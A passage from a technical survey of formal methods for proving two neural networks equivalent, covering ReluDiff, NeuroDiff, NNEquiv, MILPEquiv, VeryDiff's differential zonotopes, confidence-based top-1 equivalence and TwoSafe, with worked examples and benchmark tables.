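to the difference at the next neuron. The term w′Δ carries the existing difference forward, and (w′ − w)n adds the difference that the changed weight creates. When the two networks are identical, both terms are zero throughout, so ReluDiff proves them equivalent in a single pass.

The ReLU step depends on a simple fact. ReLU never decreases, and it never rises faster than its input, so

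ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n)

always lies between 0 and Δ. A small difference before the ReLU therefore stays small after it, even if both neurons are unstable. ReluDiff distinguishes nine cases, according to whether each of the two neurons is always on, always off or unstable, and tightens the bounds where it can.

On the running pair, the inputs of the second neurons differ by 0.2x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.2 on the square. The difference after the ReLU also lies between 0 and 0.2, and the first neurons do not differ. ReluDiff thus obtains the exact range of T − R in one pass, whereas NNEquiv has to split the square to prove ε-equivalence even for ε = 0.3. ReluDiff does not need to treat the thin slice between the lines where the second neurons switch as a separate case.

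ReluDiff loses precision in deeper networks because it usually replaces the formula with plain numbers when a neuron is unstable. Here, 0.2x₂ becomes the interval from 0 to 0.2, which no longer shows that the difference is zero when x₂ is zero. As a result, terms that should cancel in later layers add up instead.

If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff tries some sample inputs in search of a counterexample and then splits the range of one input in half. It chooses the input by multiplying the width of each range by a bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients. In an example by Paulsen and colleagues, the single-network tool ReluVal would split x₁, which influences the output most, whereas ReluDiff splits x₂ because the networks differ most in how they respond to it. ReluDiff also rounds its intervals outwards to guard against floating-point errors.

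Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep more of the symbolic information at unstable neurons. Suppose the difference Δ before the ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The difference after the ReLU is at most the larger of 0 and Δ, and the line

(Δ − l) · u/(u − l)

is never below either. For Δ between −0.4 and 0.4, this gives the upper bound 0.5Δ + 0.2, where ReluDiff would use the constant 0.4. A similar line bounds the difference from below. NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable for the difference at an unstable neuron, so that its error can partly cancel in later layers. Each new variable makes the matrices larger and can remove references to older ones, so NeuroDiff limits their number and favours the earliest layers.

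Paulsen and Wang compare the methods on a small network and a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting separate bounds for the two networks gives a range of [−21.83, 21.12] for the difference. ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56], the sloping bounds to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding one variable to [−1.65, 1.18].

The two improvements together tighten the bound on the output difference by more than the sum of their separate effects. On a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, where every pixel could change by up to 8 grey levels, a version of ReluDiff with better bounds on the individual neurons proved an average bound of 3.80 in one pass. The new variables alone lowered this to 3.77 and the sloping bounds alone to 2.39, but together they lowered it to 1.30.

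The experiments with ReluDiff and NeuroDiff all compared a network with a copy whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 such problems, while the two single-network tools it was compared with each proved at most 413. On the ACAS Xu networks with ε = 0.01 and a 30-minute limit, the improved ReluDiff left 52 problems unproved and NeuroDiff left only 5. These results are strong evidence for tracking differences when the weights are nearly the same, but they provide little evidence about retrained networks.

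### Runtimes in 2021

Teuber and colleagues tested the NNEquiv-L variant on their nine benchmark pairs, again using one thread, a three-hour limit and the median of three runs. The 1-1 and 1-2 pairs are ACAS Xu networks, and the others classify digits.

| Pair | Property | NNEquiv-L (seconds) | MILPEquiv (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 | over 10,800 |
| 1-1, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 85 | over 10,800 |
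| 1-2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 | over 10,800 |
| 1-2, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 109 | 320 |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 | 3.9 |
| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 | 26 |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 | 386 |

NNEquiv was faster on four of the five ε-equivalence tasks, and MILPEquiv ran out of time on three of them. On top-1 equivalence, NNEquiv was slower on three of the four tasks, by a factor of about 25 on the medium pair.

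The kind of network explains the results in the table at least as well as the kind of equivalence does. All the top-1 tasks involve digit classifiers, and NNEquiv also lost the only ε-equivalence task on digits. The table therefore does not show that NNEquiv suits ε-equivalence and MILPEquiv suits top-1 equivalence.

NNEquiv's linear-programming solver took about ten times longer per problem on the digit classifiers than on ACAS Xu. The number of constraints could not explain the difference, so Teuber and colleagues suspected the number of input variables, which is 64 for the digits and 5 for ACAS Xu.

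Network size probably matters as well. An original ACAS Xu network and its retrained copy together have 600 ReLUs, so MILPEquiv may need up to 600 binary variables for the neurons alone. The digit classifiers in its earlier tests were far smaller, with 84 ReLUs in one pair. No benchmark pair combines many inputs with as many neurons as the ACAS Xu pairs, or few inputs with few neurons, so the benchmarks cannot separate the effect of network size from that of the number of inputs.

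Nine pairs of small networks are too few for a general ranking, and Teuber and colleagues called for more benchmarks. They chose input regions that were hard for the exact version of NNEquiv, so the regions are not a fair sample of what a user might want to verify. Choosing NNEquiv-L for its speed on the same nine pairs slightly favoured NNEquiv.

Kleine Büning (2022) covers both methods in the dissertation *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks* and reports that they are particularly strong on networks with different structures. The rankings apply to the tools of 2021, and Teuber and colleagues later revised those rankings in experiments with VeryDiff.

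### When the weights differ more

ReluDiff could only be compared with NNEquiv on the two retrained ACAS Xu pairs, because the distilled networks differ in structure from the originals. Teuber and colleagues also ran ReluDiff on networks with truncated weights, where the weights differed by about 0.00009 on average, and it finished quickly. In the retrained pairs, the weights differed by about 0.48, roughly 5,000 times as much. On these pairs, ReluDiff was much slower than NNEquiv for ε of 5 or less, and it could not prove equivalence within the time limit for ε of 0.05 or less.

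The term (w′ − w)n may explain this. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons with values between 0 and 1, and the weights on their connections to one neuron in the next layer differ between the two networks by the average amount. The new difference at that neuron then has a range about 0.005 wide with truncated weights and about 24 wide with retrained weights. Later layers multiply this range by their own weights and add more differences, while the goal is to prove a final difference below 0.05.

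Once the difference is as large as the values themselves, tracking it is little better than bounding each network separately. ReluDiff then has to halve the input ranges many more times, and each round can double the number of pieces. Even on truncated networks, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 pieces for ACAS Xu property 4, while ReluVal, which does not track differences, needed more than 66 million.

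NNEquiv does not benefit from tiny weight differences between the two networks. Teuber and colleagues left the truncated benchmarks out of their main comparison because the tools by Paulsen and colleagues were clearly faster and more precise on them.

The 2021 experiments did not include NeuroDiff because no implementation was available to the researchers. This is a substantial gap, because Paulsen and Wang found that NeuroDiff's sloping bounds help most when the difference ranges are wide but still contain much symbolic information. NeuroDiff might therefore have coped better with retraining than ReluDiff did.

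### Tighter tolerances

Teuber and colleagues also varied ε from 500 down to 0.005 on the ACAS Xu pairs. All three tools took longer as ε shrank. A rough bound is enough for a large ε, but for a small one NNEquiv must replace more approximations with splits, and MILPEquiv's solver must branch on more binary variables. The distilled copy of network 1-2 was not equivalent to the original for ε = 0.005, so no tool could prove equivalence at that tolerance.

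MILPEquiv timed out on three of the four pairs when ε was 0.05 or less. Teuber and colleagues describe NNEquiv-L as at least ten times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks in this range, although it was only about three times as fast on the fourth pair at ε = 0.05. They suggest that NNEquiv benefits because it uses the order of the layers when it refines an approximation, while the general-purpose solver receives only a list of variables and inequalities. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

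### Finding counterexamples

NNEquiv had its clearest advantage over MILPEquiv on networks that were not equivalent. For each of the nine pairs, Teuber and colleagues sampled random inputs until they had 100 on which the two networks violated the property. They drew a box around each of these points, using the same box size as in the runtime tests, and gave the tools two minutes to find a counterexample in each of the 900 boxes. They also ran a second version of MILPEquiv that skips the slow calculation of bounds. That calculation helps with proofs but can delay the search for a counterexample.

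| Tool | Counterexamples found | Average time when successful (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NNEquiv-L | 890 | 2.7 |
| MILPEquiv | 305 | 14.9 |
| MILPEquiv without bound calculation | 315 | 7.2 |

The solver's behaviour suggested that MILPEquiv spent most of its time looking for a first feasible solution, meaning any values that satisfy all the inequalities. To find one, the solver has to find consistent values for the binary variables of both networks. NNEquiv determines the neurons' states as it moves a set through the layers, so it reaches concrete pairs of outputs much sooner.

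Every box was centred on a counterexample that random sampling had already found, so running both networks on the centre point would have solved all 900 tasks almost instantly. The test shows that NNEquiv finds violations faster than MILPEquiv, but not that either tool finds violations that sampling would miss. Showing that would require boxes whose counterexamples are so rare that random inputs seldom hit them.

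## VeryDiff: bounding the difference between networks directly

NNEquiv computes the outputs of the two networks separately and subtracts them at the end. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff instead use intervals to follow the difference through the layers. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented at TACAS 2025, follows the difference with zonotopes. It approximates every unstable neuron rather than enumerating paths. If the result is too loose, it halves the input region and tries again on each half.

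### Three zonotopes

VeryDiff propagates three zonotopes through the layers together. One contains the neuron values in R, another contains those in T, and the third, the differential zonotope, contains the differences R − T between corresponding neurons. The zonotopes for R and T start as the input box. The differential zonotope starts as zero because both networks receive the same input.

VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers, because otherwise their neurons don't correspond. NNEquiv does not have this restriction. The layer widths can differ, because VeryDiff can pad the narrower layer with neurons that always output zero.

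All three zonotopes use the same input variables α, so a choice of α selects the same input in each. They also contain error variables from approximated ReLUs, some from R, some from T, and some that appear only in the differential zonotope. Teuber and colleagues prove that for every α, the three zonotopes contain R's output, T's output and the difference between them, respectively. They prove this layer by layer, showing that affine and ReLU steps both keep the true values inside the zonotopes.

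### The affine update

Let x be the values in R before an affine layer and y the values in T. R's layer has weights W_R and biases b_R, and T's has W_T and b_T. The difference after the layer is

(W_R x + b_R) − (W_T y + b_T) = W_R(x − y) + (W_R − W_T)y + (b_R − b_T).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the two terms with W_R y cancel. VeryDiff substitutes the differential zonotope for x − y and T's zonotope for y. The new difference is therefore the old difference times R's weights, plus the weight difference times T's values, plus the difference in biases. This step adds no approximation error. ReluDiff uses the same identity with the roles of the networks swapped.

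The formula also shows why similar weights help. Suppose an approximated neuron in T has an error of up to 0.5, and its connection to the next layer has weight 1 in R and 0.99 in T. The term with T's values then adds an error of up to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the difference. Subtracting two separate zonotopes would add almost the full 0.5, plus the error from R.

### The ReLU update

The ReLU step has nine cases because each of the two neurons can be on, off or unstable. The neuron in R has input x, and its counterpart in T has input y.

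| Neuron in R | Neuron in T | Difference after the ReLU | New error variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| on | off | x | no |
| off | on | −y | no |
| on | on | x − y | no |
| unstable | off | R's approximated output | no |
| off | unstable | minus T's approximated output | no |
| unstable | on | (x − y) + max(0, −x) | yes |
| on | unstable | (x − y) − max(0, −y) | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and x − y | yes |

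If both neurons are stable, the difference is a linear expression that VeryDiff already has. If one is off and the other is unstable, the difference is the output of the unstable neuron. VeryDiff has already enclosed that output in a parallelogram for the network's own zonotope, so it reuses that enclosure with the same error variable.

When R's neuron is unstable and T's is on, VeryDiff uses the identity ReLU(x) = x + max(0, −x). The difference ReLU(x) − y is then x − y, the difference before the activation, plus max(0, −x). This last term equals ReLU(−x), so a parallelogram can enclose it, which adds a new error variable. The case with the roles reversed works the same way.

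For example, take R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and T(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂), with x₁ between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. T's second neuron is always active in this box, while the input of R's second neuron ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The difference between the second neurons before the ReLU is −0.2x₂. Adding the parallelogram for max(0, −x) bounds the difference after the ReLU between −0.2 and −0.083. Its exact range is −0.2 to −0.1.

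If both neurons are unstable, VeryDiff relies on the same fact as ReluDiff: the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and the difference before it. Call the earlier difference Δ and suppose it ranges from l to u. VeryDiff encloses the new difference in a band with slope

λ = u/(u − l),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The band's height is the larger of −l and u. For Δ between −0.4 and 0.4, the slope is 0.5 and the band reaches from 0.5Δ − 0.2 to 0.5Δ + 0.2. The upper edge is the sloping bound that NeuroDiff uses.

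NeuroDiff can give its upper and lower bounds different slopes, but the edges of a zonotope's band must be parallel. This makes the band loose when l and u are far from symmetric. For Δ between −0.1 and 0.3, the lower edge is 0.75Δ − 0.225, which falls to −0.3 although the true difference is never below −0.1. In return, the zonotope keeps a link to the inputs, so terms can cancel in later layers.

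### The running pair

On the unit square, the old difference is zero when the networks enter their first layer, so only the weight difference matters. The first neurons have the same weights and do not differ. The second neurons differ by

(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − 0.8x₂) = −0.2x₂,

which ranges from −0.2 to 0.

The first neuron is on in both networks, so its difference stays at zero. The second is unstable in both. Since u = 0, the band has slope 0 and runs from −0.2 to 0. The output layer has the same weights in R and T, so it simply adds the two differences. VeryDiff obtains

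−0.2 ≤ R(x) − T(x) ≤ 0,

which is the exact range, in one pass and without a split. It proves ε-equivalence for every ε above 0.2.

Subtracting the two separate zonotopes, as NNEquiv does, gives a range from −0.556 to 0.5. ReluDiff tracks the difference without zonotopes and finds the same exact range as VeryDiff, so the gain here comes from tracking the difference.

The result depends slightly on which network is R. If we swap the two networks, the difference before the ReLU is 0.2x₂. The formula then gives a slope of 1 and a band from 0.2x₂ − 0.2 to 0.2x₂, so the final range is −0.2 to 0.2. This range proves ε-equivalence for the same values of ε but no longer shows which network has the larger output.

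### Halving the inputs

To check ε-equivalence, VeryDiff uses the closed formula to compute the smallest and largest differences that the differential zonotope allows, so it needs no linear programs. If these bounds are too wide to prove equivalence, it looks for a counterexample by running both networks on the centre of the input box and on the inputs where the approximation predicts the largest violation. If none of these inputs gives a real violation, it splits the box in half along one input dimension and analyses both halves from the start.

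To choose the input, VeryDiff estimates how much each one contributes to the width of the output bounds. An input contributes directly through its own generator and indirectly by helping to make neurons unstable, since unstable neurons add error variables. Teuber and colleagues point out that an ordinary zonotope does not record which inputs contributed to an error variable. VeryDiff therefore stores a list of influences for each error variable when it approximates a neuron.

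In the output of R, the generators for x₁ and x₂ have sizes 0.75 and 0.25, and the error variable has size 0.25. The error comes from a neuron to which both inputs contribute 0.5, so each input receives another 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, for totals of 0.875 and 0.375. The same calculation for T gives 0.889 and 0.367. If VeryDiff had to split the square, it would halve the range of x₁.

This is a questionable choice, because the weight that differs belongs to x₂. VeryDiff adds up each input's influence on each network's output and ignores its influence on the difference. ReluDiff instead selects the input to which the two networks respond most differently. Teuber and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their heuristic beat simpler ones.

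Because every piece stays a box, VeryDiff can keep using the closed formula, whereas NNEquiv needs linear programs after a neuron split.

Halving may never finish, however, because the line where a neuron switches usually runs diagonally across the inputs, so some boxes always straddle it. Suppose the task is to prove that R never exceeds 2, which is true. On a square of side h in the corner (1, 1), the input of the second neuron ranges from −h to h, the parallelogram is h/2 high, and the upper bound on R is 2 + h/2. The bound for the box in that corner therefore stays above 2 however small the box becomes, whereas a single neuron split proves the property.

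If the limit were 2.01, boxes with sides shorter than 0.02 would be enough. Halving therefore causes trouble mainly when the true value is at the limit or extremely close to it. Teuber and colleagues accepted the loss of completeness because VeryDiff solved more problems in practice than complete tools did.

### The 2025 evaluation

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with five other tools on ε-equivalence, using one processor thread and a two-minute limit per problem. The aircraft problems, with ε = 0.05, compare ACAS Xu networks with copies missing 5% to 30% of their neurons. The digit problems, with ε = 1, compare a classifier that has 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons with a copy missing 5% of its neurons. In some digit problems, every pixel can change by 3 to 6 grey levels. In others, 15 to 24 chosen pixels can take any value and the rest stay fixed.

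NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its program checks only one output of the network, usually the one for the predicted class. VeryDiff checked the same weaker property in that comparison. The last column gives VeryDiff's median speedup on the problems that both tools solved.

| Problems | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Median speedup of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (306) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | – |
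| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
| Digits (701) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| Aircraft, one output (338) | VeryDiff | 169 | 161 | – |
| | NeuroDiff | 121 | 79 | 43.1 |
| Digits, one output (1,089) | VeryDiff | 457 | 242 | – |
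| | NeuroDiff | 410 | 48 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff produced the most proofs in all four groups, and its median speedup was above 10 in eight of the nine comparisons. It settled all but three of the aircraft problems. The results for the digit problems omit MILPEquiv because it ran out of time so often that Teuber and colleagues stopped it after the first 400. It had found 7 proofs and 28 counterexamples on those.

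NNEquiv proved none of the digit problems, so the speedup of 12.6 over it comes entirely from counterexamples and is little evidence of faster proofs. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup of 517 over α,β-CROWN may be exaggerated, because that tool's settings for digit classifiers reserve 80% of its time for tightening the bounds on individual neurons. The number of problems solved is a fairer measure for that comparison. α,β-CROWN also ran without a graphics processor, although much of its design is meant for one, so a user with suitable hardware could see a smaller gap.

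VeryDiff found 62 counterexamples on the digit problems, fewer than α,β-CROWN (110) and NNEquiv (103). Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because it runs attacks before it starts a proof, and they left adding such attacks to VeryDiff for future work. NNEquiv's result suggests that following concrete paths is also a good way to find counterexamples.

To measure the effect of the differential zonotope, Teuber and colleagues also ran a version of VeryDiff that subtracts the separate zonotopes instead. On the digit problems, the differential zonotope raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352, and the version without it stopped working altogether when the permitted changes to the images were large. On the aircraft problems, the differential zonotope raised the number of proofs only from 149 to 150, and the typical problem took slightly longer.

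VeryDiff's lead over NNEquiv on the aircraft networks must therefore have other causes. Two likely ones are that it runs fast without linear programs and that halving works well with only five inputs. The evidence that tracking differences helps comes mainly from the networks with many inputs.

The evaluation also does not show how VeryDiff would perform on the retrained aircraft networks, where NNEquiv beat ReluDiff in 2021. The problems in the table use networks that were pruned but not retrained. Teuber and colleagues also tested digit classifiers that they retrained after pruning 21% or 51% of the weights. The differential zonotope raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484 out of 3,200 problems, but they did not run NNEquiv in that test.

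### General verifiers on a combined network

Early tests with ReluDiff suggested that verifiers for single networks perform poorly on two networks combined into one. Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged that conclusion in 2024 with a method that passes the combined network to α,β-CROWN. If they are right, specialised tools are hardly worth building, since general verifiers improve every year.

The 2025 results support part of their case, since a good general verifier clearly outperformed NNEquiv, the specialised tool from 2021. Given the stitched networks, α,β-CROWN proved 121 aircraft problems, more than three times as many as NNEquiv, and 175 digit problems, none of which NNEquiv could prove.

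It did not overtake VeryDiff, which proved twice as many digit problems. Teuber and colleagues regard this as conclusive, but only for networks with similar weights. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's own program because, they said, it relies on α,β-CROWN. In future, they want to build differential zonotopes into general verifiers such as Marabou, which would make the dispute less important.

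*SimCert* (2026), which introduces probabilistic certificates for compressed networks, agrees with Teuber and colleagues. It describes stitching as the naive encoding and attributes the tighter bounds of differential methods to the strong similarity between a network and its compressed version.

### Why the difference bound does not help with classes

Teuber and colleagues found that the differential zonotope, which tightly bounds the difference between the networks, made VeryDiff worse at proving top-1 equivalence. On two sets of digit problems, VeryDiff found 1,401 and 885 proofs with the differential zonotope, compared with 1,433 and 895 without it. It also found fewer counterexamples, 131 and 53 compared with 152 and 74. Computing the differential zonotope takes time that VeryDiff could have used to examine smaller boxes.

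A short calculation explains the result. Suppose R chooses class k, let j be any other class, and let D = R − T be the difference between the outputs. The lead of class k over class j in T is

T_k − T_j = (R_k − R_j) − (D_k − D_j).

Top-1 equivalence requires the lead in T to be at least zero whenever R chooses k. The only constraint on R is that its lead, R_k − R_j, is at least zero. If D_k − D_j can be even slightly positive, the formula allows the lead in T to be negative, so the difference bound cannot prove the property near R's decision boundary, no matter how tight it is. The bound would help only if it showed that D_k − D_j is never positive, which is unlikely for two independently adjusted networks.

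VeryDiff can still prove top-1 equivalence where the separate zonotopes show that both networks give the same class the highest score by a clear margin. Like NNEquiv, it solves a linear program for each pair of classes. The differential zonotope adds a constraint to this program, but it rarely changes the answer. Since the argument does not depend on zonotopes, Teuber and colleagues consider the limitation fundamental to all differential methods.

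The running pair shows both possibilities if each network again has a second output that always equals 2.1. R − T lies between −0.2 and 0 for the first output and is zero for the second. If R assigned an input to the first class, T would too, because T's first output is never smaller than R's. When R assigns an input to the second class, the bound guarantees only that T's first output exceeds R's by at most 0.2, which does not rule out the disagreement at (1, 1).

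### Requiring confidence from R

If R's winning class leads by at least t, its lead in T is at least t − (D_k − D_j), so the two networks choose the same class if the bound on D_k − D_j is at most t. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where R is confident.

Classifiers commonly turn their scores z into confidences between 0 and 1 with the softmax function, which gives class i the confidence

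e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

T is δ-top-1 equivalent to R, for a threshold δ of at least 0.5, if T predicts the same class as R on every input where R's confidence is at least δ. The definition places no requirement on T's confidence.

Softmax is not linear, so the condition does not fit into a linear program directly. But if class i has confidence of at least δ, multiplying out the fraction gives

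(1 − δ)e^(zᵢ) ≥ δ · (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so (1 − δ)e^(zᵢ) ≥ δe^(zⱼ) for every other class j. Taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

VeryDiff sets t to the right-hand side, which is 0 for δ = 0.5, about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99.

In the running example, R's second class has to lead by 0.2, or a confidence of about 0.55, to guarantee agreement. The two networks are therefore δ-top-1 equivalent for every δ from 0.55 upwards. They are not top-1 equivalent because they disagree at (1, 1), where R's confidence is only 0.525. The bound from subtracting separate zonotopes would require a lead of 0.556, or a confidence of about 0.64.

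The condition on the lead is exact for two classes. With more classes, it also admits some inputs on which R's confidence is below δ. For example, with five classes and δ = 0.9, R's confidence can be as low as 0.69, when the winning class leads each of the other four by exactly 2.2. VeryDiff therefore requires agreement on more inputs than necessary. Its proofs remain sound, but a counterexample may be invalid because R's confidence on it is below δ.

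An important advantage of the new property is that it can hold on large regions, whereas full top-1 equivalence usually fails outside small boxes around chosen images because pruning nearly always changes some decisions. But the new property gives no guarantee for inputs on which R is unsure, and it holds trivially if R never reaches the confidence δ. It also relies on R's confidence being meaningful, which Teuber and colleagues think is reasonable because anyone who uses R as the reference already trusts it.

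Teuber and colleagues tested the property on small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such networks could help filter the collider's data in custom hardware, with very little time for each event, so pruning is attractive. The tested networks had 16 inputs, five classes and two or four hidden layers. The team pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons, trained the networks a little more, and checked 40 pruned copies on regions of different sizes with thresholds from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

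VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 problems. Many of the copies were poor classifiers. Those with four hidden layers that had lost 30% or more of their neurons classified only about a third of the jets correctly, compared with three quarters before the neurons were removed. Of the remaining 173 problems, VeryDiff proved 77 within ten minutes each, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems that both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten of the 40 copies, and VeryDiff gave one for each of those ten at the same or a lower confidence threshold.

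The differential zonotope now helped, though less than the comparison with α,β-CROWN might suggest. VeryDiff proved 70 problems both with and without it. It proved another 7 only with the differential zonotope, all with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, and another 3 only without it, all with the threshold 1 − 10⁻⁷. In one case, VeryDiff with the differential zonotope completed a proof for δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff made four times as many splits in ten minutes and had covered only 19% of the region.

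This pattern fits the theory. As δ approaches 0.5, the required lead approaches zero and the property becomes ordinary top-1 equivalence. As δ approaches 1, few inputs qualify, and the separate zonotopes are good enough. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the difference bound helps most at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

In tests on networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, the differential zonotope typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times as fast when the total weight difference was below 20. The speedup shrank as the weight difference grew. It was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, perhaps because approximation errors build up over more layers. Teuber and colleagues advise anyone who plans to verify equivalence to make networks wider rather than deeper.

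### One network on two nearby inputs

The same three zonotopes can compare two runs of a single network. TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues built on VeryDiff's code in 2026, checks global robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input never change the class. No useful classifier fully satisfies this, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. TwoSafe therefore requires the classes to match only when the network is confident about at least one input. A weaker version of the property requires a match only when the network is confident about both.

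VeryDiff compares two networks with different weights on the same input, while TwoSafe compares two runs of one network on different inputs, so its affine update only multiplies the old difference by the weights. The difficulty is in representing the initial inputs. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1 and can change by up to 0.1. If both runs use the same variable for this input, the zonotopes describe only pairs of equal inputs, and the proof doesn't cover any other pairs. If the runs use independent variables, the difference ranges from −1 to 1 instead of −0.1 to 0.1.

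Athavale and colleagues give the two runs one shared variable α and one small variable each, β and γ:

x = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05β,  y = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05γ.

Both inputs stay between 0 and 1, and their difference 0.05(β − γ) stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Every allowed pair can be written this way, and Athavale and colleagues checked the proof of this with the proof assistant Isabelle. For example, α = −1, β = −1 and γ = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1.

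This encoding, applied to both inputs of R, shows that changing each input by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2, and subtracting two separate zonotopes would give a bound of 0.7.

Refinement also has to change, so TwoSafe halves the range of one of the variables. Halving α gives one piece in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another in which they lie between 0.45 and 1. These pieces overlap, so every pair is in at least one of them. Cutting the input range at 0.5 for both runs would instead lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

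An earlier verifier for this property handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved it for a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs that recognises a person's activity from sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.001 in each input and a confidence threshold of 0.6, the proof took 1.4 seconds and needed no splits. For changes of up to 0.01, TwoSafe succeeded only at a threshold of 0.99. The network was trained with a form of regularisation that tends to make verification easier, so other networks of this size may be harder to verify.

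An ACAS Xu network took much longer, although it has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. With changes of up to 0.001, TwoSafe needed 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and almost two hours at 0.7, and it ran out of time at 0.6. The weaker version of the property held at 0.6, after 168,798 splits. Athavale and colleagues found no input on which this network reaches the required confidence, so its guarantees may apply to no inputs. They found such inputs for every other network they tested.
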